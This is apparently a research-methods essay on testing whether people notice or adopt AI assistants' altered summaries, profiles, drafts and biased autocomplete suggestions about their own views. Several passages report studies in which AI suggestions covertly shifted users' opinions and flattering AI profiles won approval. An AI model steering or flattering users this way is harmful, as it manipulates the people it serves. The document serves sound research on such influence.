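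Correcting the summary should take no more effort than approving it. In an ordinary chat, a person can approve with one word but has to type a sentence to object, so some will let an error stand to save time. Two equal buttons, "This is right" and "Change something", reduce this problem. The second could open the summary for editing. *Rewriting the Self* (2026) likewise had participants edit first-person accounts of their own situations that an AI had openly rewritten. They had rated the rewritten text as less true to their current self, by an average of 1.29 points on a five-point scale, and their edits showed which parts didn't fit. In a swap experiment, edits would also show whether people restored their original answer or settled for something in between.

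The request to explain should be neutral, for example "Please say a little about how you see tradition". "Why does tradition matter so much to you?" would repeat the altered answer and make disagreeing more awkward. The assistant should also ask only once. Nepal and colleagues found that the chatbot repeated its requests for a decision when people hesitated, and that the people it pressed most ended the study with the most doubt about their careers. The doubt may have led to the repeated requests rather than resulted from them, but asking once avoids the problem.

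The fresh questionnaire should repeat the statement whose answer was altered, in its original wording, so that the researcher can compare the two ratings. It should also include new statements about the same value, because someone who remembers the summary may repeat the old answer to be consistent. To prepare such a form, a researcher could follow Rahman and colleagues, who split a standard 57-item values questionnaire into three sets of 19 and had 100 people complete all three. Scores on broad groups of values agreed well across the sets, but average differences between sets reached 0.37 points on a six-point scale, so a researcher should vary which form comes first. Each set also had only one item for each of the 19 narrower values, so a single set would be a weak measure of tradition alone.

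### What each comparison group isolates

After seeing an altered summary, people may change their answers for reasons unrelated to the alteration, such as having just talked with an assistant or completing the questionnaire a second time. Comparison groups separate these causes from the effect of the alteration.

| Group | What participants receive | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| Altered summary, assistant | One wrong answer, presented in a chat | The case of interest |
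| Faithful summary, assistant | The same chat with their real answers | The effect of the alteration itself |
| Altered summary, person | The same words from a human researcher in the same chat window | Whether it matters that the source is an AI |
| Altered summary, plain form | The same words on a survey page | Whether the chat adds anything |
| No summary | Both questionnaires and an unrelated task of equal length | How far answers drift without any summary |

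The faithful summary is the most important comparison, because a conversation with an assistant can by itself shift people's stated values. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, participants advised other people on dilemmas that set personal interests against obligations to others. Those who had first discussed the dilemma with an AI model then gave personal interests 0.31 to 0.43 points more weight in the values questionnaire than those who had read the fixed text, although the models had instructions not to promote any value. The difference had disappeared by the next task. Extra time on the dilemma may explain part of it, because the chats took longer than the reading. Without a group that receives the faithful summary, a researcher could easily mistake such a shift for adoption of the altered answer.

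The plain form shows whether conversation makes people more likely to accept or adopt the altered answer. People may find it harder to contradict an assistant that is waiting for their reply than to correct a web page, or they may find it easier because they can type "no, that's wrong". The trial behind the career chatbot made a similar comparison by having some participants answer nearly identical questions on a static form. In the larger study, those who used the chatbot ended slightly less committed to their career plans and slightly more doubtful, so the format can affect how people see themselves even when the questions hardly change.

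The human comparison is harder to set up, because participants have to believe that a person is writing to them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy. Even without a label, 98% of participants recognised it as an AI. A member of the research team should therefore introduce themselves and answer a few ordinary questions before sending the summary. At the end, participants should say whom they thought they were talking to. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also cite evidence from 2025 that conversations persuade people about equally well whether they think they are talking with an AI or a person. The human comparison is therefore the first group to drop if money is short, although being persuaded by an argument is different from accepting a false record.

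Researchers can compare noticing directly across the three groups with altered summaries. Comparing adoption also requires a faithful summary from each source, because the source might move people's answers even when the summary is accurate. To claim that people adopt an assistant's alteration more readily than a person's, researchers must measure how much answers differ between the altered and faithful versions for each source, then compare those differences. The full design has seven groups: three sources with two versions each, plus the group with no summary.

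### When the assistant departs from the plan

Fixed text guarantees the summary's content, but a model that handles the rest of the conversation can still spoil the test, most obviously by correcting the alteration. If the participant's real answers are in its instructions or earlier in the chat, it may restore the 20 for tradition or point out the mismatch. The simplest protection is to give the model only the altered record. It then has no conflicting answers to reconcile and needs no instruction to deceive the participant, which it might refuse to follow or might reveal.

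In the British experiment, the server running the chatbot received no information about which disclosure a participant had seen, so the chatbot could not adapt to it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr still found five conversations in which the chatbot declined to argue for the policy, and one in which it revealed its assigned strategy. Such cases were rare among the 1,500 conversations, but a chatbot might refuse more often when asked to misreport someone's own words than when asked to argue for a policy.

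A second failure is that the model argues for the altered answer. After a participant hesitates, it might add that traditions give people a sense of belonging. The experiment would then measure persuasion, which can be powerful. The British chatbot moved people's support for a policy by 12.6 points out of 100 when they saw no disclosure. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, report that short persuasive chats shifted moral judgements for two weeks, while neutral chats did not. Praise could have a similar effect if the model calls an explanation of the altered answer thoughtful. Fixed replies avoid both problems. The assistant can say "Thanks, I've changed that" and move on if the participant objects, and say only "Thank you" if they explain the answer.

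The third failure is that generated summaries in the faithful group may contain unplanned mistakes. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) documents language models inventing facts about users in the profiles they store. Summaries can also change the tone of the original. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, AI summaries framed product reviews positively, and customers were 32% more likely to buy after reading a summary than after reading the original review. If the "faithful" summaries contain errors too, the comparison will understate the effect of the planned alteration. Unplanned errors in the altered group may also raise the rate of noticing, since people report swaps more readily when they have reason to doubt the experimenter's competence.

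Software can first compare the summary on the participant's screen with the planned text, character by character. It can also flag technical faults, which affected 38 of the British conversations. Human coders should then read the rest of each transcript and mark any correction, argument, praise or unplanned claim about the participant. The researcher can keep coders from knowing which group a transcript belongs to by showing them the record the assistant was meant to present, rather than the participant's real answers. Planned alterations will then look correct, so only departures from the plan will stand out.

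In a large study, language models can do some of the coding once the researcher has tested them against human coders. Nepal and colleagues had two people independently code 100 chatbot messages and 100 participant messages. They tested candidate models on the messages where the coders agreed, then chose a model for each category by a rule fixed in advance. The hardest category was whether the chatbot had raised a doubt of its own or only followed up one the participant had mentioned. A coder looking for added arguments will face much the same problem, because the assistant may be repeating the participant's reasons.

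The human check is necessary because models can miss many cases. In *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026), a model found only 15 of the 30 turns that human annotators had marked as drift. Asking the assistant to report its own errors is even less reliable. *The Personalization Mirage* compared models and found that those reporting fewer unsupported inferences about users tended to make more, although this result is exploratory.

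Participants' messages need checking too, because an explanation written by another chatbot doesn't show how the participant understood the altered answer. An AI-text detector flagged 6% of the British participants. The share was under 1% among those who wrote fewer than 50 words and 19% among those who wrote more than 200, so asking for one or two sentences is safer than asking for a paragraph. Wu also disabled copying and pasting, which discourages using a chatbot but can't stop someone from retyping its answer.

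Before the study, the researcher should decide which failures will count, and afterward report how many occurred in each group. The main analysis should keep all participants in their randomly assigned groups. If the assistant corrects itself mainly when participants express doubt, removing those conversations would also remove the people most likely to notice the altered answer. A second analysis can leave out the failed conversations to show whether they affected the result.

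## Testing AI-written profiles, drafts and suggestions without a swap

An assistant can change how people describe themselves without misreporting anything they said. It can offer a profile they like better than their own answers, rewrite their account of a bad week in a more hopeful tone, or finish their sentences in a way they hadn't planned. Researchers can study all three without altering people's recorded answers. They then measure uptake, meaning the adoption of an AI's wording or view for whatever reason.

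These designs don't give participants a false record of their own words, so they are easier to justify than a covert swap. But participants' agreement is harder to interpret, because an AI's profile may be accurate.

### Picking out one's own profile

One way to deal with this problem is to add foils, which are deliberately wrong descriptions shown beside the real ones. Yun and colleagues used them in both of their tests. In the first, a language model answered five questions as if it were the participant, in four versions. One version drew on the person's month of chats and another on their questionnaire scores. The other two were foils, one based on randomly chosen values and the other on the opposite of the person's own values. Participants rated all four versions, unlabeled, on a scale that went up to 6.

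| What the AI's answer drew on | Three personal questions | Community or individual freedom | Wealth and responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's chats | 4.83 | 4.95 | 4.80 |
| The person's questionnaire scores | 4.62 | 4.50 | 4.85 |
| Random values | 3.70 | 3.35 | 3.55 |
| Opposite values | 2.27 | 3.10 | 2.85 |

Comparing the model's answers only with their opposites would have made the model look more accurate than it was. On the personal questions, the answers based on chats scored 2.56 points higher than the opposite answers but only 1.13 points higher than the random ones. Participants sometimes gave the random answers middling ratings because they were "nice", or general enough to fit anyone's values.

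Foils can also be partly true. One man gave both the imitation and its opposite a 6, and explained that they described different sides of his outlook. Researchers should therefore have people rate possible foils in a pilot and discard any that many people accept.

Another difficulty is that "like me" covers both opinions and style. Yun and colleagues point out that an answer could score well by matching a person's tone while misstating their values. This is the error people are most likely to miss when an assistant drafts an email, so it would be better to ask separately "Is this what you think?" and "Is this how you would say it?"

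The second test used charts of 19 values, again without labels. Participants chose between their own questionnaire chart and its reverse, then between the model's chart and its reverse, then between their own chart and the model's. The first two rounds check whether people can recognise a wrong chart at all. The results section gives a count only for the last round, in which five of the 20 participants chose the model's chart.

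Those five may have found the model's chart more accurate. But if ten people recognised their own answers and the other ten guessed, the split would also be 15 to 5 on average. The earlier rounds could help separate these explanations, because people who can't read the charts should often pick the reversed ones too. An option for "both fit equally well" would identify people who understood the charts but saw little difference between them. With only 20 participants, the share of similar people who would prefer the model's chart could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 49%.

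The interviews give some reason to take the five participants seriously. One said she had misread parts of the questionnaire, and another said she tended to choose answers in the middle of the scale. A third thought the model had done best on the questions he found ambiguous. But at least the first gave her explanation after seeing the model's answers, which may have influenced it.

The clearest sign of uptake came when participants read the model's reasons for its questionnaire answers. One man had rated the importance of a secure and stable country at 5 out of 6. The model had given it a 2 because the subject never came up in his chats, which is weak evidence that he didn't care about it. The model's explanation, written in the first person, was that he didn't really think about it. "Wait, this one is really true," he said. Yun and colleagues call this automation bias, the tendency to trust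 a machine's output over one's own judgement.

Other participants disagreed with the model's ratings. It gave one woman a 6 for wanting to avoid shame, citing her remark that she existed as if she were embarrassed to exist. She had given herself a 3 and stood by it, saying she didn't really care what other people thought of her. Neither reaction shows how these people would rate themselves if asked again. To find out, a researcher could show half the participants the model's ratings with explanations and half the ratings alone, then have everyone answer the original questions again with the ratings and explanations hidden.

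### Descriptions that fit almost everyone

Foils matter even when a profile gets excellent ratings, because people readily agree with descriptions that would fit almost anyone. Psychologists call this the Barnum effect. *Would you be impressed*, which applies principles of stage magic to chatbots, gives a typical Barnum statement: "Recently, you have had to recover from a disappointment?" It also describes how the magician James Randi gave a class of students personal horoscopes and asked how accurate they were. The students rated them highly, then learned they had all received the same one.

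Researchers use much the same procedure. In *The Effect of Analytic Cognitive Style on Credulity*, all participants received the same profile and rated the accuracy of both the profile and the method behind it on a seven-point scale. Any agreement with a shared profile must come from something other than knowledge of the individual.

According to *Personality assessment usage and mental health among Chinese adolescents*, the effect is stronger when the content is positive, the source seems scientific and the procedure looks professional. An assistant's profile can easily meet all three conditions, because it may flatter the user and it comes from an advanced technology that appears to have analysed months of conversation.

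High ratings are weak evidence that a profile is accurate. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) compared personality profiles from a standard questionnaire with profiles from a chatbot. Participants rated the accuracy of both at about 4 out of 5, and those who rated one highly tended to rate the other highly too. Both methods may have worked well for the same people, but the ratings would look much the same if some participants agreed with any reasonable description and others were hard to please.

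Asking people to choose between their real profile and a foil is more revealing, if enough people take part. In *Evaluating the capability of large language models to personalize science texts* (2024), 23 participants chose between their true profile and its opposite, and 14 chose correctly. Guessing could easily produce that result, but this doesn't prove they were guessing, because in a group this small at least 17 would have had to choose correctly to clearly beat chance.

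In the same experiment, participants chose a profile straight after reading science passages, which the researchers had personalised for one group. That group seemed somewhat better at picking the true profile, though the difference could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that the passages may have influenced the choice. If so, people may recognise a profile partly because they have just read text written to suit it. Researchers should test recognition before participants see anything tailored to them.

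The best foil depends on what the researcher wants to know. For the profile in the opening case, a complete reversal would mainly catch people who weren't reading. Another participant's real profile is a harder test, because it describes a believable person and many people share the same broad values. A Barnum profile ("you value your independence, but the people close to you matter too") shows how much people approve of pleasant generalities. A profile that is right about everything except tradition most closely matches the opening case. All the versions should be about equally long and flattering, and researchers should give participants the same account of the profiles' source.

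In ordinary use, people have only one description to judge. Researchers can reproduce this by showing each person a single profile, chosen at random from the real one and the foils. If 80% of people approved their own profile and 60% approved a stranger's, most of the approval would have little to do with accuracy. Showing someone a stranger's profile comes close to a swap, but the assistant presents the profile as its impression of the person and makes no claim about what they said.

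### Drafts in the first person

Unlike a profile, which describes a person, a draft is written in that person's voice. *Rewriting the Self* tested responses to such drafts in the summer of 2024 with 28 participants, nearly all graduate students. Participants wrote about a recent stressful experience and rated their own text. OpenAI's GPT-4o then rewrote it more constructively, keeping the first person, and participants rated the new version on the same five-point scales.

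Participants found the rewritten text less true to their current self but closer to the person they wanted to be. Ratings of how well it matched that ideal self rose by an average of 0.61 points, and 54% of participants reported an increase. Their sense that the text was their own fell by 1.93 points, with 79% reporting a decrease.

A single question such as "Does this sound like you?" would have hidden this split. Someone who approves a profile that calls them patient may mean that they are patient or that they would like to be. Yun and colleagues tried to prevent this confusion in their questionnaire by telling people to answer as they were, not as they wished to be. *Rewriting the Self* asked about both, which shows when an AI's description appeals to people as an ideal.

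People may also have an emotional reason to keep a description that isn't quite true. After reading the rewritten version, 61% of participants reported less negative emotion, and 75% said their emotions were less intense. There was no comparison group, so part of that relief might have come from the writing itself or from a few minutes passing.

The interviews suggest that people accept or reject a draft phrase by phrase, so an overall rating would average out different responses to its parts. One participant softened a sentence in which the AI had them "commit" to embracing their identity, because committing was hard and they didn't feel confident saying it. Another corrected a passage in which the AI had misunderstood what happened. One woman said the word "beneficial" had made her think about a past relationship in a new way, but when a draft in the same form had her announcing solutions,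 she reacted with "Why are you trying to be me?"

Participants also disagreed about the first-person voice. Some said it made the suggestions feel as though they were "really coming from me". Others said they would have taken the same advice more easily if it had addressed them as "you", because it wouldn't have pretended to know how they felt. A researcher could test the effect of the voice by randomly assigning people to read the same interpretation in the first or second person, then checking which version influenced their later accounts more.

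The drops in the ratings are hard to attribute to AI. People had just written the first text themselves, so their sense of ownership probably started near the top of the scale and would have fallen after anyone else's rewrite. To test this, comparison groups could receive a light grammar correction or a rewrite by a person. Participants also knew that an AI had changed their words, and the researchers asked them to go through the changes in detail, so their alertness is weak evidence of how carefully someone reads a draft before sending it.

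The ratings also don't show whether anyone's view of the stressful event changed. To test that, researchers would have to ask participants to describe the event again a week later, without the draft. Coders who don't know which version each person received could then look for interpretations that first appeared in the AI's text. If the woman who found the word "beneficial" useful described her relationship in those terms a week later, that would be better evidence that she had adopted the AI's description than a rating on the day.

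### Suggestions that move opinions

Experiments with autocomplete provide much stronger evidence about cause, because researchers can assign suggestions at random. Later experiments followed the design of *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, in which more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Waldron reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) that people whose assistant was biased towards one side were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with that side as people who wrote without AI. They were also more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

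*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, *Science Advances*, March 2026) extended this work in two experiments with 2,582 people. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. One group wrote unaided. Another saw suggestions of about 24 words as they typed, all favouring standardised tests, and could accept them by pressing tab. A third read the AI's arguments as a fixed list before writing. Everyone then gave their opinion of standardised testing in a survey that included unrelated topics to disguise its purpose.

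People who used the biased autocomplete ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than people who wrote unaided. The fixed list had a weaker effect. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that part of the influence comes from getting people to work the AI's views into their own writing. That is plausible, but people may also have paid more attention to suggestions that kept appearing mid-sentence than to a list they read once.

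About 30% of participants with autocomplete accepted none of its suggestions, yet their opinions shifted too, so reading the suggestions may be enough to shift opinions. However, participants chose whether to accept suggestions, so those who accepted none may have differed from the unaided group in other ways. Some may also have paraphrased a suggestion instead of pressing the tab key, which a count of accepted words would miss.

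In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. People who received biased suggestions while writing moved from their earlier position towards the AI's, while those who wrote unaided did not.

Most participants seemed unaware of any influence. About three quarters of those who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Most rejected the idea that the assistant had influenced their thinking or arguments.

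These answers show that people didn't see the suggestions as biased or believe they had been swayed, but not whether they noticed that their opinions had changed. Someone could notice the change and credit their own reflection while writing. The influence may even have led people to call the suggestions balanced, since an argument sounds more reasonable once someone agrees with it.

The second experiment could have tested this by also asking participants, "What did you answer a few weeks ago?" Someone who moved from 2 to 3 on the death penalty and recalls having answered 3 has not noticed the change, while someone who correctly recalls the 2 could at least notice it. The group that wrote unaided would show how often people misremember such answers anyway. The extra question would make the autocomplete design much more like a choice blindness experiment, but without showing participants a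 false record of their answers.

The researchers told some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards, but neither warning reduced the shift. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the team had been very surprised, because similar warnings have worked against misinformation. The warnings' failure suggests that ignorance of the bias did not make people susceptible. But someone can know that an assistant is biased without recognising its influence on a particular sentence. Williams-Ceci wonders whether warnings would work better if they appeared beside the biased suggestions.

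The experiments also do not show why opinions moved. Williams-Ceci lists three possibilities: people may have adjusted their opinion to match what they had written, inferred their opinion from their own text, or found the AI's arguments easier to recall. The first two depend on what people wrote, so they would not easily explain a shift in anyone whose essay used none of the AI's ideas. Coding the essays for borrowed arguments as well as accepted words would show how many such people there were, if any.

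An AI assistant can influence what people write even if they accept only ideas they agree with. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), people who wrote with an opinionated assistant accepted only such ideas, but the assistant determined which ideas they considered. The researchers caution that their work does not strictly establish cause, but the same process could affect a self-description. Someone writing a dating profile might receive ten suggestions, eight of them about family, home and old customs. Even if they accepted only the true ones, the profile could make them seem much more traditional than they are.

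Testing that case would take only a few changes to the autocomplete design. Participants would rate their values, including tradition, some weeks in advance. They would then write a short text about themselves with suggestions that lean towards tradition, lean away from it or cover a wide range of values, and complete a fresh questionnaire. The group with wide-ranging suggestions would serve the same purpose as the faithful summary in a swap experiment. Until someone runs such a study, it is unwise to assume that people's ratings of their own values move as far as their opinions on fracking or standardised tests. The experiments on those opinions also measured only short-term effects.

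### Forgetting whose idea it was

People may know at the time that an AI suggested something but later remember it as their own idea. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Memory Gap*, tested this with 184 people. In the first session, participants proposed solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, giving each idea in a few keywords and then writing a sentence about it. They used a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences, which produced four combinations. When they used the chatbot, they had to paste in its words instead of typing their own.

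About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence they remembered working on, they said whether the idea and the wording had each come from them or from working with AI.

| Who produced what | Correct about the idea | Correct about the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Own idea, own wording | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI idea, own wording | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Own idea, AI wording | 64.0% | 80.0% |
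| AI idea, AI wording | 79.3% | 89.2% |

In the second row, where people had put an AI's idea into their own words, they claimed the idea as their own 62% of the time, a higher error rate than a coin toss would give. Their average confidence was 80 out of 100, and they were hardly any more confident when they were right than when they were wrong.

The format of the test probably contributed to this. The second session showed only the sentences, not the original keywords, and 58% of participants said that cues such as tone and grammar could help them identify the source. Someone who recognises their own style in a sentence may reasonably conclude that the idea was theirs too. This would also explain why people often credited the AI with their own ideas when it had supplied the wording. Showing the keywords separately would reveal how much of the error comes from using style as a clue.

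People who don't remember a source have to guess, so Zindulka and colleagues used a statistical model to separate memory from guessing. They estimated that people who recognised a solution remembered the source of the idea 39% of the time and the source of the wording 62% of the time. When people guessed, they tended to credit themselves with the ideas and the AI with the wording. The percentages in the table therefore reflect both memory and these guessing habits.

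Some of the unseen sentences offered new solutions to problems that participants had worked on. The researchers included invented names to make them distinctive, as in a proposal to clean the sea with magnetic kelp called AquaClean. Participants still said they remembered working on 39% of these new solutions. Without such items, researchers would mistake a general readiness to say "yes, that was me" for memory.

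Forgetting a source is different from missing a substitution, because a participant who copied an idea from the chatbot knew at the time where it came from and may have judged it sensibly before using it. The experiment also compared working with AI only to working alone. Earlier research had found that people claim each other's ideas after brainstorming together, so showing whether AI makes the problem worse would require a comparison with human partners.

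Self-descriptions differ from solutions to plastic pollution because people have a lifetime of other evidence about their own values. That evidence might help them recognise an idea that came from elsewhere, or it might make an AI's phrase feel familiar from the start. A researcher could test this by having people write about themselves partly with an assistant, then asking them a week later who first made each of a list of statements, such as "family rituals keep me grounded". The list should include their own statements, the assistant's, and some that neither of them made. Participants should also rate how well each statement describes them, because someone can forget where a description came from without believing it.

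### Choosing between the designs

Each design answers a different part of the question, and a researcher can combine several in one study. For example, participants could rate their values, write about themselves with randomly assigned suggestions, and then rate their values again. They could then try to recall their first ratings and, a week later, identify which phrases came from the assistant. The recall question should come after the second ratings, since thinking about an earlier answer could bias the new one towards it.

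| Design | Uptake | Awareness | Cause | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating one AI profile | Whether people approve it | Little, unless they can compare it with their first answers | None | Whether they approve it because it is accurate, flattering or vague |
| AI profile with foils | Whether people prefer it to wrong profiles or to their own answers | Whether they can recognise a wrong profile | Whether its content affects approval, if people receive profiles at random | Whether approval changes how they later describe themselves |
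| First-person draft, rated before and after | Which phrases people keep, and whether the text fits their current or ideal self | Which differences they object to when asked to look | Little without a comparison group | Whether they would notice the same differences in everyday use |
| Biased suggestions | How far later answers move towards the AI's position | Whether people see the bias; whether they notice their own change, if asked to recall their first answer | Strong evidence that the suggestions moved the answers, if assigned at random | Which mental process moved them, unless the design separates reading from writing |
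| Memory test for sources | Whether people later claim the AI's ideas or wording as their own | Whether they remember the source, not whether they knew it at the time | Whether AI involvement affects memory, if conditions vary systematically | Whether they believe the idea, or whether a human partner would have the same effect |

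## Finding out whether people noticed

To tell people like Ana, who missed the error in her profile, from people like Dev, who saw it and let it go, researchers can listen for objections, offer a button for changing the answer, ask questions afterwards, or measure response times and pupil size. Each method misses some people who noticed, and most also count some people as having noticed when they did not.

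### Objections and change buttons

A spontaneous objection such as "I didn't choose this face" is the most convincing sign that a person has noticed a substitution. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, had 32 people in Singapore choose one face from each of several pairs on a computer and type reasons for ten of their choices. The software had swapped the face on five of those ten trials. Participants objected to 17% of the swaps and never objected to a face that hadn't been swapped.

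Silence is much harder to interpret. Of the 12 people who objected at least once, seven let a later swap pass without objecting, and only one reported all five. Some probably missed the later swaps, but others may have noticed them and felt that they had already made their point.

A change button makes objecting easier, but the meaning of a press depends on the button's label. People who press "I chose the other card" are reporting a mismatch, but people can press "I actually prefer the other face" either because they noticed a mismatch or because they changed their mind. Either button also suggests that the answer on the screen might be wrong.

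People may even press the button when the answer is right. *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) gave 80 people the "I actually prefer the other face" button, which they pressed on 1.6% of untouched trials and 23% of ordinary swaps. On some other trials, the software dragged the mouse cursor to the wrong card but then showed the face the person had wanted. People rejected that face 59% of the time, and were very confident about it. They seem to have concluded that the result was wrong because the movement had felt wrong. Someone whose finger slips on a phone might likewise "correct" an accurate summary.

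### Questions asked afterwards

Taya and colleagues followed the task with increasingly specific questions. They first invited comments on how to improve the tasks, then asked, "Did you notice any problems with the task?" Another 12 people then described the swaps, bringing the total to 24 of 32 (75%). Finally, participants were told that there had been two groups, and that one had sometimes seen a face they had not chosen. Asked which group they thought they had been in, 26 (81%) chose the group with swaps. Everyone had been in that group, so it is unknown how many would have given the same answer if there had been no swaps.

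A general question gives people a chance to mention something they had thought too minor to interrupt for. But people can easily answer "no" when they are unsure. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* shows this for a related failure, in which people overlook a visible object while concentrating on something else. In one experiment, participants judged which arm of a cross was longer while a red line flashed to one side. Afterwards, 29% said they had noticed nothing unusual. When these people then had to say which side the line had been on, 64% were right, against the 50% expected from guessing, so as a group they had taken in more than they reported.

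Researchers also worry about the opposite error, that people who learn of a trick will claim they suspected it all along. *No evidence that post-experiment beliefs about deception cause participants to overreport suspicion* tested this by telling some participants about the deception before asking whether they had been suspicious. Telling them did not increase the suspicion they reported. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the answers are accurate. According to the Association for Psychological Science, nobody has systematically validated such questions about suspicion.

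Asking people to pick out the altered items is a stricter test, because a vague feeling that something was off is not enough to pass it.

### Noticing without saying so

In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) combined several of these measures to find out how often people notice a swap and keep quiet. In their first experiment, 41 people looked at 30 pairs of colour photographs and chose the one they thought had received the higher rating in a photography contest. On 16 trials they then saw a single photograph for five seconds and explained aloud why they had chosen it, but on eight of those trials it was the one they had rejected. An experimenter sat in the room throughout but never mentioned that anything might go wrong.

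After the last trial, the researchers asked whether participants had noticed anything special, told them about the swaps, and gave them a questionnaire about what they had noticed and why they had kept quiet. Participants then marked the pairs they thought had been swapped on a sheet showing all 30. A second experiment, with 23 people, used much the same procedure, but with black-and-white photographs of women's faces, as in many earlier studies.

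| | Colour photographs | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Altered trials | 328 | 184 |
| Reported at the time | 56.4% | 59.8% |
| Picked out afterwards | 84.5% | 43.5% |
| Neither | 7.0% | 26.1% |
| Picked out afterwards, among those not reported at the time | 115 of 138 (83%) | 20 of 68 (29%) |
| Untouched pairs wrongly picked out | 3.3% | 8.7% |

Ten people in the first experiment never objected but later picked out about as many swaps as everyone else. Nine of the ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Eight said they had given reasons for choosing those pictures. Such reasons are not confabulation, because the people giving them knew they had chosen something else. One participant reacted to the first two swaps with "Huh? I did not choose that", then explained the choice anyway. A researcher who read only the explanations would have counted this person as choice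 blind.

Of the people who objected to some swaps but not others, 13 explained why they had sometimes stayed silent. Eleven had thought they had pressed the wrong key, and seven had suspected a fault in the experiment. Some had been waiting until they were certain. On the sixth swap, one participant told the experimenter that they had sometimes thought they had chosen the other picture but hadn't been sure, and that this time they were very sure.

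The results with faces are less clear. All 22 people who answered the question said after debriefing that they had noticed the swaps, but they could pick out fewer than half of them. Memory was part of the reason, since they failed to pick out nearly half of the swaps they had objected to aloud, compared with 13.5% in the first experiment. So a person who can't identify a swap afterwards may have noticed it and forgotten.

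A rough correction assumes that people pick out a swap they noticed silently as often as one they objected to (52.7%), and a swap they missed as often as an untouched pair (8.7%). People picked out 29% of the unreported face swaps, so under these assumptions they noticed about 47% of them. The same calculation gives 96% for the photographs. Objecting aloud probably makes a swap more memorable, and if so, the true figures are higher.

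But asking people to pick out the swapped pairs can also make them look more observant than they were. Someone who noticed nothing at the time might see both pictures on the sheet, remember talking about the one on the left, and realise that they much prefer the one on the right. They would then correctly mark the pair as swapped. The same reasoning seldom leads people to mark an untouched pair, because they remember talking about the picture they prefer. So people may have worked out the swaps this way even if they wrongly marked few untouched pairs.

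### Hits and false alarms

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in perception research, measures how well people can tell altered answers from untouched ones separately from how readily they say that something is wrong. It uses the hit rate, which is the share of altered answers that people call altered, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of untouched answers that they call altered.

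The theory assumes that every answer gives the person some feeling of mismatch, weak or strong, and that the person reports an alteration when the feeling passes a certain threshold. Altered answers produce stronger feelings on average, but the two kinds overlap. The distance between their averages, measured in standard deviations, is the sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

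Here z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. In the photograph experiment, the average hit rate for picking out swaps was 0.844 and the average false alarm rate was 0.033:

d′ = z(0.844) − z(0.033) = 1.01 − (−1.84) = 2.85

A d′ of 0 would mean that people could not tell swapped pairs from untouched ones. At 2.85, a person with no bias toward either answer would classify about 92% of pairs correctly. Grassi and colleagues calculated d′ separately for each participant and report a mean of 2.73. This differs from the pooled figure of 2.85 because z is nonlinear, so calculating d′ from average rates gives a different result from averaging individual scores. For the faces, the pooled calculation gives about 1.20, and the reported mean is 1.23.

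The threshold has a measure of its own, called the criterion:

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

A positive value means that people lean towards saying nothing was wrong. The value was about 0.41 for the photographs and 0.76 for the faces, so people were cautious even after learning that swaps had happened. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* found similar caution (0.45) in an experiment in which 71% of the people shown an unexpected object reported something unusual, as did 7% of those shown nothing extra.

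Without false alarms, a noticing rate can't be interpreted. Suppose a researcher tests two assistants and asks everyone afterwards whether the summary contained a mistake:

| | Said "yes" after an altered summary | Said "yes" after a faithful summary | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 60% | 20% | 1.10 |
| Assistant B | 70% | 45% | 0.65 |

These numbers are invented. People are worse at telling assistant B's altered summaries from its faithful ones, but they complain more about both, so they seem to notice more of its errors if you look only at the first column. Complaints about faithful summaries would be common in a test with an assistant, because even an accurate paraphrase rarely matches how a person would put it.

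Each participant in this example gives only one answer, so nobody has a hit rate of their own. The researcher has to pool the answers and calculate a single d′ for the group, as *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* did with about 25,000 people who each faced one critical trial. This pooled value can hide a mixture of people who saw the error plainly and people who saw nothing.

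The calculation can also mislead when false alarms are very rare. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues interrupted a computerised faces task with a fake Windows error. An actor playing the experimenter then fixed it, either confidently or while admitting that he lacked the skills. On the next swap, 44% of participants who had met the incompetent experimenter pressed "I chose the other card", compared with 11% who had met the competent one and 13% who had no interruption. False alarms stayed at about 2%.

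The formula gives a d′ of about 0.8 without the interruption and 1.9 with the incompetent experimenter, which suggests that people had become better at spotting swaps. If they had only become more willing to object, false alarms should have risen to about 16%. But people who see the face they really chose may feel no mismatch at all, so even those eager to complain would have nothing to report. The same figures could therefore come from people who would have noticed the swap anyway and now felt free to say so. In two further experiments, participants who had reason to doubt the researchers' competence did make slightly more false alarms, which Marchant and colleagues take as a sign that they had lowered their threshold for reporting.

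### Pupils and response times

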